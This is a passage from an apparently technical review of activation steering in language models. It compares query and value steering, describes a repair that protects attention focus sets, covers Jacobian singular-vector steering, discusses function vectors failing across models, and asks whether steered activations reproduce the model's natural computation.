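Changing attention patterns alone can steer a model. Torop and colleagues added mean-difference vectors only to queries, so any effect had to begin with a change in which positions heads attend to. They compared this query steering with value steering on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In Llama-3.1-8B, query steering worked better on multiple-choice questions, with 84.4% correct, compared with 79.0% for value steering and 72.0% without steering. Value steering worked better for free-form answers, with 83.1% both true and informative, compared with 65.8% for query steering and 46.1% without steering.

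Torop and colleagues suggest that query steering helps with multiple choice because the right answer is already in the prompt, where a head can give it more weight. This fits the algebra, since a query vector can only change the weights on existing sources, while a value vector adds content. In Gemma-2-9B, the two methods were nearly equal on multiple choice (86.8% and 86.0%), so only the result for free answers clearly held in that model.

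Redirecting attention can steer a model, yet freezing the attention patterns mattered little. One possible reason is that the steering vectors were too weak to change the queries much. Torop and colleagues strengthened each kind of steering until the output began to deteriorate, and found that vectors added to the queries could be 3 to 8 times as strong as those added to the values. A vector in the residual stream affects both at the same strength, so its effect on the values may degrade the output before the queries change much. This explanation is still a guess, because Cheng and colleagues didn't vary the strength in the freezing test.

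The content of the vector probably matters too. *Steering Where to Listen* (2026) uses models that take audio and text, and derives a vector from the difference between two sets of inputs that have the same recording but different instructions. One instruction tells the model to focus on the meaningful part of the recording, and the other tells it to focus on the entire recording. The paper reports that adding this vector to the residual stream redirects attention across time. A difference between two instructions about where to listen might affect queries more than a difference between accepting and declining a request.

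Redirecting attention can also take it away from words the model needs. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, call the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of a head's attention its focus set, and the rest its tail. In prompts of about 250 tokens, the focus set contained fewer than 30 tokens. Query steering often moved attention from the focus set to the tail, and the effect grew with steering strength. In one arithmetic problem, the steered model wrote that the prompt didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did.

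Keeping every attention weight unchanged would prevent this, but it would also remove the entire effect of query steering. Luo and colleagues confirmed that even an approximate version largely eliminated the steering. They therefore protect only the balance between focus and tail. For a focus token $a$ and a tail token $b$, they compute

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(k_a-k_b)(k_a-k_b)^\top\big]$$

from ordinary prompts. The average squared change in the gap between the two tokens' scores is then $r^\top\Sigma\, r/d$. They remove from $r$ the leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are the directions that change this gap most.

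Suppose two focus tokens have keys $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, and a tail token has the key $(0,0)$. The steering vector $r=(-1,1)$ changes their scores, before division by $\sqrt d$, by $-1$, $-3$ and $0$, so both focus tokens lose ground to the tail. Here

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and its leading eigenvector is $(1,0)$. Removing that direction leaves $r=(0,1)$, which changes the scores by $1$, $-1$ and $0$. The steering now mainly shifts attention from the second focus token to the first.

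Luo and colleagues apply this repair to the 20% of heads where steering disturbs the balance most. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Measure | No steering | Query steering | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative answers | 46.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |
| Average of four ability benchmarks | 60% | 27% | 55% |
| Finding a fact in 16,000 tokens | 97.8% | 72.6% | 88.2% |

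The vector in the last row is meant to make the model put its response in quotation marks. The model did so in 36% of cases with ordinary query steering and 72% with the repair, so at this length the repair also improved the steering. With only 1,000 tokens, the repair made the steering slightly weaker.

This is good evidence that steering and damage depend partly on different changes in attention. When Luo and colleagues tested the two parts of the vector separately in the repaired heads, the removed part caused most of the damage, and the remaining part caused most of the steering. They suspect that the remaining part shifts attention among the focus tokens, as in the example, but they have not tested this directly.

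### Directions that later layers amplify

A steering vector can also come from the model's own derivatives. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand take the Jacobian $J$ from an earlier layer to a later one and find the unit vector $v$ that makes $Jv$ longest. This is the first right singular vector, the direction in which a small change at the earlier layer has the largest effect at the later one. This Jacobian can come from a single prompt, while the Jacobian lens averages over many texts.

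Computing the full matrix would take a lot of computation, so Ayyub and Strand use power iteration. They start with a random vector, multiply it repeatedly by $J^\top J$, and rescale it each time. If $J$ stretches the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, $(1,1)$ becomes $(9,1)$ and then $(81,1)$, which points almost exactly along the first coordinate. Finding several such vectors for one pair of layers takes about as much computation as 15 forward runs, which makes it practical to examine every pair of layers in a model.

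In Qwen3-14B, the Jacobian vectors had stronger effects than mean-difference vectors on seven evaluations of AI risk and carried over better from one evaluation to another. They performed nearly as well as MELBO, a method that takes more compute and searches for large changes without the linear approximation, although MELBO had a modest advantage when the model wrote full responses. Steering effects were easiest to find in prompts where either response was plausible for the model.

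The comparison shows that sensitivity is a good guide to which directions steer the model. It is weaker evidence about routing, because a direction can have a large effect through the MLPs at its own position as well as through attention. To isolate routing, we could compute the singular vectors of only the part of the Jacobian that links position 3 at the earlier layer to position 10 at the later one. Even then, the method would find the directions the model could transmit most strongly, which may not be the ones it transmits on ordinary inputs.

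### Failures in other models

Vectors that work well in one model often fail in another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. On 11 tasks, such as translation and naming capitals, they compared each model's accuracy using function vectors with its accuracy when given five examples. With settings close to the original ones, only 20% of model-task combinations reached 90% of the five-example accuracy. A search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised this to 52%, which is still optimistic because it uses the best result for each combination.

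The search also suggested that a task can depend on many heads rather than a few. In one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for capitals had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. Translation from English generally needed more heads than translation into English.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors come mainly from the colon just before each answer. Its attempts to make them work in Gemma 3 models without any examples failed.

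A steering vector can fail even when the model has a route for the task. The information may be spread over more heads or positions than the vector covers, or the prompt may supply competing information. Todd and colleagues added their vectors to prompts that showed no consistent task, whereas Cheng and Zhang patched one position in a prompt full of examples of a different task, and nothing transferred.

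### Does the model compute from the steered vector?

A successful vector can also point along a direction that the model never uses. Suppose the score of an answer is $x_1+x_2$, and on natural inputs the heads write only to $x_1$. Adding $(0,1)$ raises the score as much as adding $(1,0)$, although no head writes along $(0,1)$. Steering therefore shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that any heads write along it. The response can also change with the input. Shu found a vector that had opposite effects in two prompt formats.

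*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested whether function vectors reproduce what the model does naturally, using past tenses in a Qwen model and English-Spanish translation in a Llama model. Each prompt had a correct version and a version with shuffled answers. As a reference, Shih and colleagues replaced the last position's vector in the shuffled run with the one from the correct run, at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table gives the effect of changing that position at the chosen layer only, as a share of the reference effect.

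| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the vector from the correct run | 0.01 | -0.02 |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Add the function vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |

At its usual strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. So the function vector doesn't steer by restoring the vector the model would normally have at that layer.

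The function vector may still be related to natural routing. The chosen layers are early, and if the heads that bring in the task come later, the natural difference at the chosen layers would be small. A function vector also sums outputs from heads at different layers and delivers them all at once. Shih and colleagues also chose the settings for a strong effect, and they acknowledge that the natural information could lie elsewhere or be spread over several activations.

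Vectors of the same length as the function vector but in other directions gave different results in the two models. In Llama, none of the four alternatives had an effect above 0.09, so the direction mattered. In Qwen, the three alternatives built from the task or from another task had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, larger than the function vector's, while a random direction had an effect of 0.18. A researcher who tested only the function vector in Qwen could have overestimated how specific its effect was.

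For comparison, Shih and colleagues built a case in which the model does compute from an edited activation. They trained a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the vector at the current state's token, without changing the text, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the edited state. It did in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the next move, the prediction changed accordingly, so the model was using the edited state to compute its answer rather than taking the answer directly from the edit.

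A function vector for the first set of rules produced the intended next state in 64% of cases. Between 6% and 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 directions used for the edit, well above the 0.4% expected for a random vector, so the function vector and the edit are probably related. Most of the function vector lies outside those directions, but later layers might still convert it into the same state that the edit produces.

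Shih and colleagues had to block attention links to find how the edited state affects the next prediction. Under the first set of rules, blocking one link in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. Under the second, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and blocking four links together removed about 69%. The edits alone did not show this difference, since one direction was enough to change the state under the first set of rules and two were enough under the second.
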